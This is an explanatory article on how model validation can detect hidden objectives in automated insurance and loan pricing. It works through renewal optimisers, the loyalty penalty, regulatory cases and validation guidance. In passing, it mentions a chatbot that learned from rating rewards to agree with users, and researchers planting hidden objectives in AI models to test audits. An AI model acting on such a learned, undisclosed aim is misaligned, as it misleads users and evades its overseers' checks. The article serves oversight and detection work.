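# How model validation detects hidden objectives in automated pricing systems

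## What are automated pricing, model validation and a hidden objective?

Automated pricing is the use of statistical models and software to set what each customer pays, usually with no person deciding the individual case. Insurers use it for home and motor cover, and banks use it for many loans. British insurers wrote more than 45 million home and motor policies in 2018, according to *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), an interim market study by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers.

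In model validation, people who did not build such models check them. They ask whether a model is sound and whether it fits its stated purpose, as set out in the firm's documents, internal approvals and promises to customers. Each part of a pricing system can pass that check while the whole system still serves an aim that the stated purpose omits or contradicts. Such an aim is a hidden objective, whether or not anybody intended it. The standard example is a system that charges customers more the longer they stay. Following one price from start to finish helps show where such an aim could enter and why a reviewer could miss it.

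### One home insurance renewal

A lawsuit produced an unusually detailed public account of a renewal system. In 2023 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial services regulator, sued two subsidiaries of Insurance Australia Group (IAG) over home insurance sold under three brands. ASIC's *Second Further Amended Concise Statement* (2025) gives the order of the calculation as an initial premium, then discounts, then government charges. The table below follows that order and adds two limits from other insurers or periods. The figures are invented, and the customer in the example paid $1,500 last year, before charges.

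| Step | Premium after the step | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Technical price | $1,000 | Statistical models of claims, plus expenses and capital |
| Demand model and optimiser | $1,650 | A statistical model, then a search over possible prices |
| Cap: at most 60% above the technical price | $1,600 | Business rule |
| Loyalty discount of 15% | $1,360 | Business rule |
| Floor: at most 5% below last year's premium | $1,425 | Business rule |
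| Government charges of 20% | $1,710 | Business rule |

The technical price is the expected cost of serving this customer: likely claims, expenses, and the capital the insurer must hold against bad years. Models estimate the claims part from facts such as whether the house has a smoke detector. The technical price does not yet take into account how the customer feels about price rises.

It enters with the demand model, which predicts how likely the customer is to renew at each possible price. According to ASIC, the inputs to IAG's model included the number of years since the customer first took out the policy, the number of other policies held with the brand and, for two of the brands, the size of the loyalty discount itself. The FCA found that some British firms used inputs less closely related to the risk, such as browser type, the time of day and where the customer shops. Firms also keep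 testing small price changes to see how many customers they lose, which gives the model recent evidence of which changes different customers will accept.

The optimiser then chooses a price. People set its goal, which may be profit, retention or customer numbers, and it balances the extra revenue from a higher price against the chance that the customer leaves. According to ASIC, IAG's process sought premiums that would cover claims and reach a desired level of profitability, along with other goals such as long-term sustainability. It was meant to give larger relative increases to customers whom the demand model rated as more likely to renew at higher prices. This step accounts for the increase from $1,000 to $1,650 in the table. A neighbour with an identical house who habitually shops around might see a much smaller increase. The practice was also normal in Britain, where only one firm in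 the FCA's sample applied the same margin to all its business.

Rules then limit the resulting price. Most of the British firms used some form of cap on how far a price could rise above cost. In a separate case against the insurer QBE, ASIC alleges two kinds of floor: a minimum premium for a given risk, and a limit on how far a renewal premium can fall from the previous year's. The limit on falls is known in the trade as "cupping". The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited* (2023), an earlier case against one of the same IAG subsidiaries, describes the mechanism in orders that both sides agreed to. The system first applied the loyalty and no-claim discounts. If the premium had then dropped by more than a set percentage, a further process began.

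In the invented example, the customer is promised 15 per cent off $1,600, which is $240. The floor reduces that discount by $65. The customer gets $175 off, or about 11 per cent, even though the discount step worked exactly as its designers intended.

Since January 2022, British insurers have also been barred from charging more for a home or motor renewal than the equivalent new business price, which is what the same customer would pay as a new customer through the same channel. In some firms, the premium can change again after the renewal letter goes out. The FCA found call-centre staff offering system-generated discounts to customers who rang up to haggle. The size of the discount depended on the premium, the number of extra products the customer held and the customer's predicted lifetime value to the firm.

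### Models and rules

The claims and demand models are statistical models that analysts fit to data, so their estimates can be inaccurate. Caps, floors, discounts and charges are rules, such as restoring the premium if it falls by more than 5 per cent. The optimiser uses the models' predictions and applies the rules, but its goal is a management decision rather than an estimate or a constraint.

The boundary of the model affects what validators examine. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US banking agencies issued in April 2026, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes deterministic rules with no such theory behind them. A demand model plainly meets that definition, an optimiser probably does, and a cupping rule probably does not. The guidance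 is addressed to large American banks and does not bind Australian insurers, and any firm may choose to review more than the definition covers. But a validation team that used the definition to set its scope could examine the demand model carefully and never read the code that cut the discount by $65.

Loan pricing follows a similar order, with some differences. The technical price of a loan covers expected credit losses, the cost of the money lent, expenses and capital, and the commercial adjustment raises or lowers the interest rate. The pricing system works only on applicants who have passed a credit decision. The expected loss also depends partly on the rate the optimiser is choosing, because a higher rate makes repayments harder to meet and the people who accept it may be those whom other lenders have turned down. Many loans fix their terms for years, so there is no annual renewal at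 which to raise the price a little more. The nearest equivalent is when a borrower does nothing at the end of an introductory rate.

### Where validation sits

Large firms commonly divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The business units that build and run the pricing system are the first. Risk and compliance staff form the second, and as Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, summarises the current version, they supply expertise, monitoring and challenge in support of management. Internal audit is the independent third line, a role that the The IIA's *Statements of Position* reaffirmed in July 2026. (The IIA is the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's standard-setting body.)

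Banks usually put model validation in the second line of defence. The Federal Reserve does not require this, because it considers the quality of a validation to depend more on the rigour of the review than on the organisation chart. Internal audit would generally judge whether the whole arrangement works, without repeating the validators' work. The guidance does ask for "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get the model changed.

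### Stated purpose and actual objective

Model validation tests a model against what the firm expects of it. Under Federal Reserve guidance, development normally begins with a clear statement of purpose, and later checks compare the model's results with its objectives and business use. A demand model's documentation might give its purpose as "to predict the probability of renewal". If the predictions are accurate, the model rightly passes. Any loyalty penalty arises in the next step, when the optimiser sets high prices for customers who are likely to renew. The Federal Reserve warns, in general terms, that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk when a firm misapplies it. But this warning only helps if the reviewer examines the whole pricing system and what the firm told its customers.

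An objective, by contrast with a purpose, is something to infer from what the system does. Four rather different things can turn up:

- An aim in the code that the stated purpose leaves out. An insurer advertises a loyalty discount while its optimiser puts the largest pre-discount increases on the customers most likely to stay.
- A side effect of a stated aim, working through correlated inputs. An optimiser with no goal but profit charges poorer households a higher margin, because the inputs that predict renewal also carry information about income.
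- An implementation error that looks like an aim. A coding fault leaves long-standing customers out of a price cut, and the resulting prices look as if the firm had penalised them for staying.
- An aim that the system learned and nobody wrote down. A chatbot trained to earn good ratings from people comes to agree with whatever the user already believes.

An undisclosed aim written into the code should be the easiest hidden objective to find, because somebody had to build it deliberately. Most firms in the FCA's study took account of whether a customer would switch or accept a higher price, and did not make this clear to the customer. A retention model that predicts this will have a specification and a budget, which a reviewer with access can read.

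Side effects leave no such trail. The FCA found that among people who bought combined buildings and contents cover, those with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than those with more. Insurers could have produced this pattern without setting out to charge the poor extra, by raising prices for people who seldom switch, if low earners switch less. A few firms had reviewed their own rating factors and changed or dropped some that unintentionally correlated with potential vulnerability. They could have found those correlations only by comparing the inputs, or the prices, across groups of customers, because the code would not show them.

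Pricing errors make it harder to infer a firm's aims from its prices. After Britain's 2022 rule came in, the regulator investigated individual firms whose figures still showed margins rising with tenure. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) reports that these inquiries generally found either that a technical pricing error had caused the breach or that the firm could explain the pattern without any discrimination. The evaluation comes from the regulator that made the rule, so it is not disinterested, but its averages show that a raw price gap proves little, because the same kind of gap can be a penalty in one market and a fair reflection of cost in another. After the reform, renewing home insurance customers still paid £49.17 more than new ones on average, down from £95.38. In motor insurance, new customers paid £109.19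 more than existing ones, which the regulator counts as a success because drivers who renew are on average much lower risks.

Learned aims rarely arise in the system in the table, because a person types in the optimiser's goal. They arise when developers train a system by rewarding results and it picks up whatever behaviour earned the reward. No specification contains the aim, and even the developers may not know about it. Researchers have therefore planted objectives in AI models so that they know what a search should find.

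Real cases can be hard to classify. ASIC alleges that IAG's subsidiaries knew the demand model was used to give larger premium increases to customers who were more likely to renew, which would make those increases an aim in the code. It also alleges that the subsidiaries did not know whether or how much the inputs linked to loyalty affected individual customers' premiums. If so, any penalty on loyalty itself was a side effect that nobody had measured. In a statement published in Insurance News' *ASIC seeks IAG financial penalty over loyalty discounts*, the insurers deny misleading anyone and maintain that they delivered on their loyalty promises. The hearing on liability ended on 1 May 2026, and the judge reserved judgment.

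### Hidden from whom?

In most of the known pricing cases, the pricing team knew what the optimiser was for, so calling its objective "hidden" requires saying whom it was hidden from. It was hidden from customers in the full sense, because firms knew the objective and did not tell them. The word applies more loosely to compliance staff and boards, because the evidence there is of poor oversight rather than concealment.

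The FCA's *Pricing practices in the retail general insurance sector*, a 2018 review of home insurers, found that governance and control of pricing were so weak that firms could not reliably assess or demonstrate whether they were treating customers fairly. A year later, the FCA found that pricing committees and boards were getting more information on pricing outcomes, but most of it concerned complaints, claims and customer service feedback. Some board packs only listed measures the firm planned to add, and a few firms gave the FCA no evidence that they could track how pricing decisions affected different groups of customers. Neither review found that pricing teams had hidden the optimiser's goal from the second line, the firm's risk and compliance staff. A director at one of these firms could have known that it optimised renewal prices, and approved, without ever seeing a figure for how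 much more a customer of ten years paid than a new customer would for the same house.

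## How does a price optimiser come to penalise loyal customers?

A demand model and an instruction to maximise profit are enough to produce a loyalty penalty, even if nobody intends one. A few lines of algebra show why, and also why adding a loyalty discount or removing customer tenure from the inputs can leave most of the penalty in place.

### The margin formula

Suppose an insurer offers a customer a renewal price, p. Another year of cover will cost the insurer c, the technical price. The customer renews with probability q, which falls as p rises, and the insurer earns nothing if the customer leaves. The insurer's expected profit is therefore (p − c) × q(p).

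The demand model supplies q(p). A common choice is the logistic curve, which *Price Optimisation for New Business* (2017) describes as popular for modelling renewals and lapses:

q(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − bp)))

The curve starts near 1 at low prices and falls towards 0 at high ones. The parameter a measures the customer's attachment to the insurer regardless of price, and b measures how strongly each extra pound increases the customer's tendency to leave. At a price of a/b, the customer is equally likely to stay or leave.

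Raising the price by a pound has two effects. The insurer collects the extra pound if the customer stays, which is worth q on average. It also loses some chance of keeping the customer, and with it the margin p − c. On the logistic curve that chance falls by about bq(1 − q) per pound. The best price is the one at which the gain and the loss balance:

q = (p − c) × bq(1 − q)

Dividing both sides by q and rearranging gives the margin:

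p − c = 1 / (b(1 − q))

*Optimal Illusion* (Miller and Moulder, 2024), a paper for Australia's Actuaries Institute, also uses a logistic renewal model, and setting its profit derivative to zero gives the same formula. The margin grows as 1 − q, the probability that the customer leaves, shrinks.

### Two customers with the same cost

For example, a switcher and a loyal customer might each cost £300 to insure and have b = 0.05, but the switcher has a = 17 and the loyal customer has a = 21.39. The best price for the switcher is £340, where q is 0.5 and the formula gives a margin of 1/(0.05 × 0.5), or £40. The best price for the loyal customer is £400, where q is 0.8 and the margin is 1/(0.05 × 0.2), or £100.

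| Price offered | Switcher renews | Expected profit from switcher | Loyal customer renews | Expected profit from loyal customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £340 | 50% | £20 | 99% | £40 |
| £400 | 5% | £5 | 80% | £80 |

With 1,000 loyal customers at £340, raising the price by £1 would bring in about £988 and lose about £24, because it would drive away fewer than one customer. The optimiser keeps raising the price until £400, where another £1 would bring in £800 but drive away eight customers worth £100 each, cancelling the gain.

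The whole £60 comes from a and the shape of the logistic curve, on which people who are almost certain to stay barely react to a small increase. The calculation does not use tenure, and the loyal customer does not have a lower b. If renewals instead fell by the same percentage with every extra pound, the best margin would be 1/b for everybody and attachment would not matter. Miller and Moulder point out that analysts usually adopt the logistic form with little thought, although it builds in the assumption that customers with a renewal probability near 50% respond most to price. In one of their simulations, customers differed a lot in how likely they were to renew and only a little in price sensitivity. The optimiser achieved half of the possible gains even when its estimates of sensitivity were pure noise, in effect just by charging more to people who tend to stay.

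Firms rarely aim only to maximise one year's profit. *Effective Methods for Measuring and Evaluating the Success of Newly Implemented Pricing* (Guelman, 2015), a set of slides by an analyst at the Canadian insurer RBC Insurance, defines the optimal set of price changes as the most profitable one that still meets a retention target for the whole portfolio. In the example, a retention target makes loyal customers relatively worse off. At £340 for the switcher and £400 for the loyal customer, the insurer keeps 65% of its customers on average. If it wants to keep 72%, the most profitable prices are about £331 and £396. The gap widens from £60 to £65 because the cheapest way to gain extra renewals is to cut the price for people who would otherwise leave.

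### Adding a loyalty discount

The insurer could promise the loyal customer 15% off. If the optimiser chose the £400 price without taking the discount into account, the discount lowers it to £340, the same as the switcher pays, and removes the penalty.

The loyalty penalty comes back if the optimiser accounts for the discount. It then searches over pre-discount prices, treating 85% of each as the amount the customer will pay. The most profitable amount for the customer to pay is still £400, so the pre-discount price becomes £400/0.85, or about £471. The renewal letter can truthfully show a £71 discount, even though this customer was never going to pay £471. A cap of 60% above the technical price, as in the earlier home insurance example, would not prevent this, because it would allow prices up to £480.

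A reviewer who tested only the discount step would miss the offset. To find it, they would need to check whether the demand model uses the size of the discount as an input, as ASIC says IAG's did for two brands.

The offset is exact only if customers care about nothing but the final price. Some may like seeing a discount and be more willing to stay. That raises a, and the optimiser would then set a final price a little above £400.

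### Why deleting tenure does not cure it

Removing tenure from the demand model stops the optimiser from penalising loyal customers only if the remaining inputs carry no information about who is loyal.

Suppose the inputs classify nine customers in ten correctly, in both groups, and the insurer keeps its two prices. Ninety per cent of loyal customers still get the £400 price and the other 10% get £340, an average of £394. Switchers pay £346 on average, so the gap falls from £60 to £48. If the optimiser could choose new prices for the two slightly mixed groups, and there were equal numbers of loyal customers and switchers, it would pick about £399.50 and £344.50, reducing the average gap to £44. Even inputs that were right only 75% of the time would leave a gap of £30 at the original prices.

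The 90% figure is invented, but insurers do hold inputs of this kind. The FCA found a few British firms using automatic renewal as a sign of willingness to pay, and at least one charged higher margins to customers who had it. *Regulating Inaction* (Coen, Gavazza and colleagues, 2026) studied 8 million motor insurance enquiries on Compare the Market, a British price comparison website. People who were younger, had cheaper cars, wanted less comprehensive cover or were out of work through sickness or disability were more likely to stop shopping around once they had a policy. An insurer could learn most of these characteristics from an ordinary application form.

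The absence of tenure from a system's inputs is therefore weak evidence that the system does not penalise loyalty, just as the absence of race is weak evidence that it does not discriminate by race.

### Where a and b come from

The optimiser needs data on how each customer would have responded to a different price, but the insurer only observes how they responded to the price in the renewal letter.

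The cleanest way to measure how price affects renewal is an experiment. In Guelman's illustration, an insurer raises the premium by 5% for 10,000 randomly chosen customers and by 10% for another 10,000. In the first group 9,200 renew, and in the second 8,700. Because the increases were assigned at random, the five-point difference must be due to the larger increase, apart from sampling error. On a £400 premium the two increases differ by £20, and a logistic curve through the two results has a b of about 0.027.

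At 87% retention, the right-hand side of the margin formula comes to about £280. An insurer probably earns far less than that on a £440 premium, so an optimiser with no other limits would keep raising the price. In Miller and Moulder's simulated portfolio, pure profit maximisation likewise moved every premium to the highest level allowed. In practice, therefore, targets and caps set by people provide much of the restraint on an optimiser.

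Experiments cost money because the insurer gives some customers a price it believes is wrong. Small price changes are less objectionable but provide less information. Halving their size roughly quadruples the number of customers needed, according to Miller and Moulder. They estimate that an insurer needs at least 5,000 to 10,000 randomly priced renewals to detect even simple differences between groups.

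Many insurers rely on past renewals instead, which can mislead because the prices were not set at random. If everybody aged 25 or over received a 5% increase, the records don't show how they would respond to 10%. Guelman cautions that standard regression software will still produce an estimate, without any warning.

Guelman and the economist Montserrat Guillén developed a way around this for motor insurance. Their method sorts past price changes into bands and estimates each customer's chance of falling in each band from details such as age and driving record. It then pairs customers who had similar chances but received different increases. If one got 5% and the other 10%, the method uses the second customer's decision to estimate what the first would have done at 10%. Analysts fill in the missing outcomes this way wherever a reasonable match exists, then fit a renewal model to the completed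 table. The method assumes that the insurer's records include everything that influenced both the price and the decision to renew, and no statistical test can confirm that.

Verschuren (2021), in *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets*, extended the method and applied it to 71,522 renewals at a large Dutch insurer, adding the prices of six competitors. Customers whose policies were already among the cheapest on the market were much more likely to leave, probably because they compared prices. Small increases also had a surprisingly large effect, perhaps because any change prompted people to look around. Insurers have long referred to leaving such customers undisturbed as "letting sleeping dogs lie". The version closest to the original method predicted up to 20% more profit with no more departures than the insurer actually had, and a more flexible version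 predicted double the profit with fewer departures.

Those predictions deserve some suspicion, because the same models chose the prices and forecast the profit. Miller and Moulder show that this kind of scoring materially overstates the gains. They also found a problem that gets worse as the optimiser is used. In their simulation, a renewal model trained on random price changes recovered the true average price sensitivity of −3.00 on their scale. A model trained on prices already set by an optimiser estimated −1.84, because the past increases were correlated with the characteristics of the customers who received them. Underestimating sensitivity leads to a higher price in the margin formula. A firm that keeps retraining on its own optimised prices, without careful correction, could come to believe that its customers mind increases much less than they do.

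### From one renewal to price walking

So far the optimiser has looked one year ahead. A longer horizon changes the price offered to new customers most of all.

Suppose the loyal customer in the example is shopping for a first policy. Signing this customer up brings an expected profit of £80 at the next renewal (£100 × 0.8). Ignoring interest and all later years, the insurer can therefore treat the customer as costing £220 rather than £300, and apply the margin formula to the first quote with £220 in place of c. If b is still 0.05 and one such shopper in five accepts the most profitable quote, the margin over £220 is £25. The first-year price is £245, which is £55 below the actual cost, and the renewal price is £400.

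British firms did something similar with lifetime value models, which add up the expected profit from a customer over several years, including add-ons such as legal cover, and subtract the costs. The FCA found that firms typically offered new customers low prices, sometimes below cost, and then recovered the loss at renewal. *A survey of personalized treatment models for pricing strategies in insurance* (Guelman, Guillén and Pérez-Marín, 2014) likewise says that many firms may prefer to give up some profit now to concentrate on the customers who will be most valuable later.

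Price walking continues beyond the first renewal partly because customers who stay are increasingly likely to be loyal. Suppose a group is half switchers and half loyal customers, all paying £340. At each renewal, half the remaining switchers leave and nearly all the loyal customers stay. Loyal customers then make up 66% of the group after one renewal, 80% after two and 89% after three. No individual has become more loyal, but an optimiser that uses tenure will predict that raising prices is less likely to drive customers away the longer they have stayed. Limits on how far a price may rise in one year then spread the increase over several renewals.

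Optimising over a longer horizon can make early price increases for existing customers smaller or larger. When Verschuren optimised three renewals together, the early increases were slightly lower, to keep the policy competitive later on. Miller and Moulder's three-year version raised prices early and eased off later to hit a volume target in the final year. A firm can also walk prices without an optimiser. The FCA found that insurers often knew little about customers on discontinued products, and might give all of them the same increase every year.

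### The economic case, and the reply

Insurers' main defence is that they have to recover what they spend on winning customers, so a firm that loses £55 on a new customer must make it up elsewhere. The FCA put the cost of attracting home and motor business at £2.3 billion a year, and home insurers' acquisition costs came to 29% of premiums.

This justifies only a limited amount of extra margin, but price walking has no natural limit. In the example, the first renewal brings in an average of £80 for each customer who joined, allowing for those who leave. That more than covers the £55, so the £100 margin in every later year recovers nothing further. The FCA found that many firms kept raising margins after recovering the initial discount.

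A better argument is that loyal customers get the later profits back in advance as early discounts, but the FCA found little evidence for it. If insurers know that loyal customers will be lucrative, they should compete to sign them up. On the figures above, an insurer that could recognise the two types at the first quote would offer the loyal customer £245 and the switcher, whose renewal is worth only £20, about £305. The FCA expected customers who knew little about how insurance pricing works to be more profitable later, so it checked whether they paid lower margins in their first year than similar but better-informed people. Its initial analysis found little sign that they did. Insurers did offer low first-year prices, but these mostly went to whoever was shopping, and people who shopped every year got them repeatedly.

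Whether that is objectionable depends largely on why the others stay. Someone who knowingly pays extra for a familiar brand has made a choice, and a rival can still win them over with a big enough discount, so charging different prices can sharpen competition. Someone who wrongly believes the renewal price is competitive will not shop around, so rivals cannot win them over. The FCA found both kinds of customer. Home insurance customers who preferred a brand they trusted paid a median margin of 39%, against 28% for those who preferred a lower price. Customers who seemed unaware of how pricing worked paid margins six percentage points higher than other customers in home insurance, and one point higher in motor insurance. The home insurance gap is decent evidence that firms were profiting from ignorance, but the motor gap is weak evidence.

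Switchers also spend time and effort searching for and changing policies, which the FCA valued from its survey at £38 a year in home insurance, or 21% of the average premium, and £42 in motor insurance. Home insurers made an underwriting profit of about £8 per policy on the core product, and the FCA found no evidence of excessive profits overall. Much of the loyalty penalty seems to have gone on introductory discounts, advertising and commission.

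Even the benefit to the firm may fade. In Miller and Moulder's simulation, optimisation raised profit by 19% in the first year compared with a uniform price change, but only 10% by the fifth, because higher prices had driven away some of the customers who were most profitable to keep. When the estimates of price sensitivity were poor and customers' true sensitivity kept changing, the profit advantage had disappeared by the fifth year and the firm had 7% fewer customers.

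Chan and colleagues estimate that Britain's 2022 ban on price walking lowered motor premiums by an average of £6.63 per policy, which counts against the claim that customers as a whole gained from the practice. They found no statistically significant effect on home premiums. Switchers do appear to have lost some of their discounts, as the industry's defenders would expect. The average price rose by £111.14 for new motor customers and £22.71 for existing ones, although inflation was also high during this period.

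Coen and colleagues are less optimistic about the ban's effect on customers who do not switch. In motor insurance, these customers still pay 40% more than the cheapest price available to them. This figure compares their price with the whole market, so it is a broader measure than the loyalty penalty, and some of them may be paying for a brand or better cover. But the ceiling on renewal prices applies to each product separately, and a new product has no existing customers. The third of firms with the most existing customers per product increased the number of products they offered by 50% after the ban, while other firms hardly changed theirs.

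## What does a validation team examine, and can it stop a model?

A validation team could test the demand model from the motor example for accuracy, find nothing wrong, and approve a system that charges a loyal customer £60 more than a switcher who costs the same to insure. The model gives loyal customers an 80% chance of renewing at £400. If the insurer offers that price to 1,000 of them and 800 renew, the forecast was right. The profit forecast was right too, because 800 customers at a margin of £100 bring in the expected £80,000. Neither check uses the £340 price that switchers pay.

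Some parts of a validation give a reviewer a better chance of finding the penalty than comparing forecasts with results does. The main American guidance on validation was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, issued *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23. In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply its *Guideline E-23* to banks and insurers from May 2027.

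None of these documents was written with renewal optimisers in mind, but a team could take an optimiser through the same steps.

### Reviewing a renewal optimiser

A review starts from the model inventory, the firm's list of its models. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects the list to record what each model is for, how its intended use compares with its actual use, and how models depend on one another. An accurate entry for the demand model would show that its predictions feed an optimiser that sets renewal prices. A reviewer most needs to see this connection, but can easily miss it if the firm records the optimiser as ordinary software, or lists the demand model, the optimiser and the discount rules as unrelated items with different owners.

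The firm then rates each model's risk, and the rating determines how often and how thoroughly validators review it. British banks are supposed to consider size, such as the number of customers a model affects, and the possible impact on solvency and financial performance. A renewal optimiser would score highly on size, but it usually improves financial performance. The Federal Reserve likewise defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. OSFI includes customer impacts among its rating factors, which gives a reviewer grounds to rate an optimiser as risky even when the firm expects to make money from it.

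The validation team next needs to find the statement of purpose. For the optimiser it might be "to maximise profit while keeping 72% of customers". The system does that, so a reviewer who checks it only against this statement will conclude that it works. The conflict appears only when somebody compares the statement with the promise of a loyalty discount, which is more likely to be in a marketing brochure than in the model's documentation. OSFI wants model risk management to involve people from across the firm, including legal or ethics professionals where appropriate. A compliance officer who knows the advertised terms may notice the contradiction sooner than a statistician.

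A reviewer should be able to answer most of the question by reading the optimiser's objective function, the formula that it maximises. If they find (p − c) × q(p) there, with a logistic curve for q, they can derive the margin formula in a few lines and see, before looking at any prices, that customers who are more likely to stay will pay more. They can also check whether the optimiser takes the loyalty discount into account, and so whether it can cancel the discount out.

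A validation team could confirm that a pricing system meets its design objectives without checking what the system maximises. In the British document, a "design objective" is a performance target, such as accuracy for a pricing model or the ability of a rating system to tell good borrowers from bad. The Federal Reserve's description of a conceptual review covers key modelling choices, assumptions and judgements, which is broad enough to include the choice of goal.

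The constraints are even easier to leave out, because many are simple rules, which SR 26-2 does not count as models. The Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to consider treating rules like models if they are complex and materially affect business decisions, and expects documented controls on the others. A 5% limit on how far a premium can fall may matter a great deal to customers, but it is simple, so a British bank could reasonably leave it out too.

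Developers also have to justify the inputs. Smoke detectors can be included in a claims model because they predict damage, and tenure passes the same test in a demand model because it predicts renewals. Validators learn more by asking which inputs change the final price without changing the technical price. If tenure appears in the demand model but not in the calculation of cost, any difference it makes to the price is margin.

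Validators look for proxies, but they often mean something different by the word. In SS1/23, a proxy is a substitute for representative data that the bank lacks, as when a lender entering a new market uses another lender's loss records. A developer could document every such substitute without considering whether automatic renewal is a proxy variable for loyalty.

A validation team checks whether the data are accurate, complete and representative of the firm's customers. Renewal records can pass all three checks and still give the optimiser all the information it needs to charge loyal customers more, because long-standing customers seldom leave. The team learns more by asking how the insurer set past prices. If the prices came from an experiment, the insurer has been measuring how large an increase different customers will accept. If they came from an earlier round of optimisation, the model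 may underestimate how strongly customers react to price increases.

### Rebuilding the model and changing its inputs

The British authority expects documentation detailed enough for an independent expert to replicate a model's estimates and results. Suppose a validator rebuilds the optimiser from its documentation and gets £340 for the loyal customer, while the live system charges £400. The live system must contain something the documentation omits, perhaps a coding error or an extra term in the formula. Replication is therefore a strong check for undocumented aims, but it can't expose an aim that is part of the documented profit formula, because a validator who follows that formula will also get £400. Comparing the system with another supplier's benchmark model wouldn't expose the aim either if both models had the same goal.

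Replication also depends on access. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may not hand over the code, data or methodology behind a product. A validator without that access can only enter customer data and study the resulting prices.

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs and watching the output. In the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, its main purpose was to find unstable models, in which a small change in an input causes an unexpectedly large change in the output. The example optimiser is very stable. Raising the switcher's attachment, a, by 1% raises the best price by about £1.70, or 0.5%, so a validator looking for sudden jumps would be satisfied.

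The same exercise exposes the penalty if the validator makes a larger change and checks how much attachment alone adds to the price. Giving the switcher the loyal customer's attachment, with the technical price unchanged, adds £60. A validator could do this with real inputs by copying one customer's record, changing only the tenure from one year to ten, and getting a price for both versions. If tenure is not an input, the two prices will match whether or not loyal customers pay more, so the validator needs to run statistical tests on the prices real customers pay as well. The validator also has to test the final price, because changing tenure in the demand model alone shows only that long-standing customers are more likely to renew.

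### Limits, approval and monitoring

A validation normally ends with conditions on how the firm may use the model. If validators approve a demand model only for forecasting how many customers will renew, anyone can see that using it to set individual prices is a breach. The same use would not be a breach if they had approved the model "to support renewal pricing".

Technical limits can restrain a loyalty penalty by accident. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants the inventory to record each model's operating boundaries, meaning the range of data behind its estimates. If an insurer has only tested increases of up to 10%, a renewal increase from £340 to £400, which is about 18%, relies on guesswork. A validator could object on those grounds without judging whether the increase is fair.

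The person who finds a fault often doesn't make the final decision. Under the Canadian guideline, a reviewer makes a recommendation and a separate approver decides, typically after considering the findings. The approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if there are compensating measures, or if the people responsible for the model justify using it. This is sensible for ordinary statistical faults, because every model has some, but it also means a finding such as "margins rise with tenure" could be filed as a known feature with a commercial justification.

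After approval, the firm monitors the model in use. The usual measures for a renewal system would be predicted and actual retention, profit and the accuracy of the claims estimates. These all look good if margins on loyal customers rise while retention holds steady, and a pricing team has little reason to question an optimiser that beats its profit target. The Federal Reserve warned in 2011 that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and may believe the risk is low simply because the results look favourable.

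A routine check of overrides might reveal more. Overrides are cases in which staff change or ignore a model's output, and banks are supposed to analyse them because a high rate suggests that the model needs work. An insurer could do the same with the discounts its call centre gives to customers who haggle, although these are not quite overrides if software generates them. If customers of ten years regularly get £50 off when they ring up, the validator has evidence that the insurer was prepared to accept less than the price in the letter.

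If a model keeps retraining, the version setting prices may no longer be the one validators approved. In the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23*, OSFI says firms should set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. An insurer whose criteria cover only accuracy could let a loyalty penalty grow at each retraining without triggering another review.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

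The 2026 guidance keeps the basic structure of American validation, in which reviewers assess whether a model's design is sound, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and monitor it in use. The Federal Reserve still asks for "effective challenge".

The new text drops much of the detail in the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance. In 2011 the Fed told banks to review every model at least once a year and to give validation staff explicit authority to challenge developers and take their findings higher up. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until they were resolved. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix, the bank was to reject the model. The new text has no annual minimum and no instruction to reject models. It lets the frequency of validation depend on the model and says only that corrective action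 "may be warranted". It also omits the warning about users who do not question favourable results.

The 2011 guidance generally called for validators to have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it was found valid. It allowed developers and users to do some of the validation work if an independent party critically reviewed it. The 2026 version puts less emphasis on who does the validation, but it mentions conflicting incentives between development and validation teams as a problem to manage.

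A separate department can produce long reports that change nothing, and a small bank with a dozen simple models gains little from a full annual review of each. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. Smaller banks fall outside it unless they have significant exposure to model risk, for example from using many complex models.

The guidance is also explicitly non-binding. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a notice from the agency that insures American bank deposits, says non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism from supervisors. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices, so SR 26-2 would not protect a bank whose loan pricing broke anti-discrimination law. But supervisors will find it harder to object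 to a weak review before any harm has appeared, which is when an objection would be most useful against a hidden objective.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance covers other AI models, so it would apply to a large bank's machine-learning model of how borrowers respond to interest rates, but not to an AI agent that negotiates those rates with them. The agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls for excluded systems under its existing risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a planned request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. It also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance issues.

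### The gap around insurance pricing

SS1/23 covers a narrower range of firms than the American guidance but a wider range of models. It applies only to British banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their required capital with their own models, and it expressly excludes insurers. Within those firms, it covers all models that inform business decisions, including a large bank's loan-pricing model as well as its capital model.

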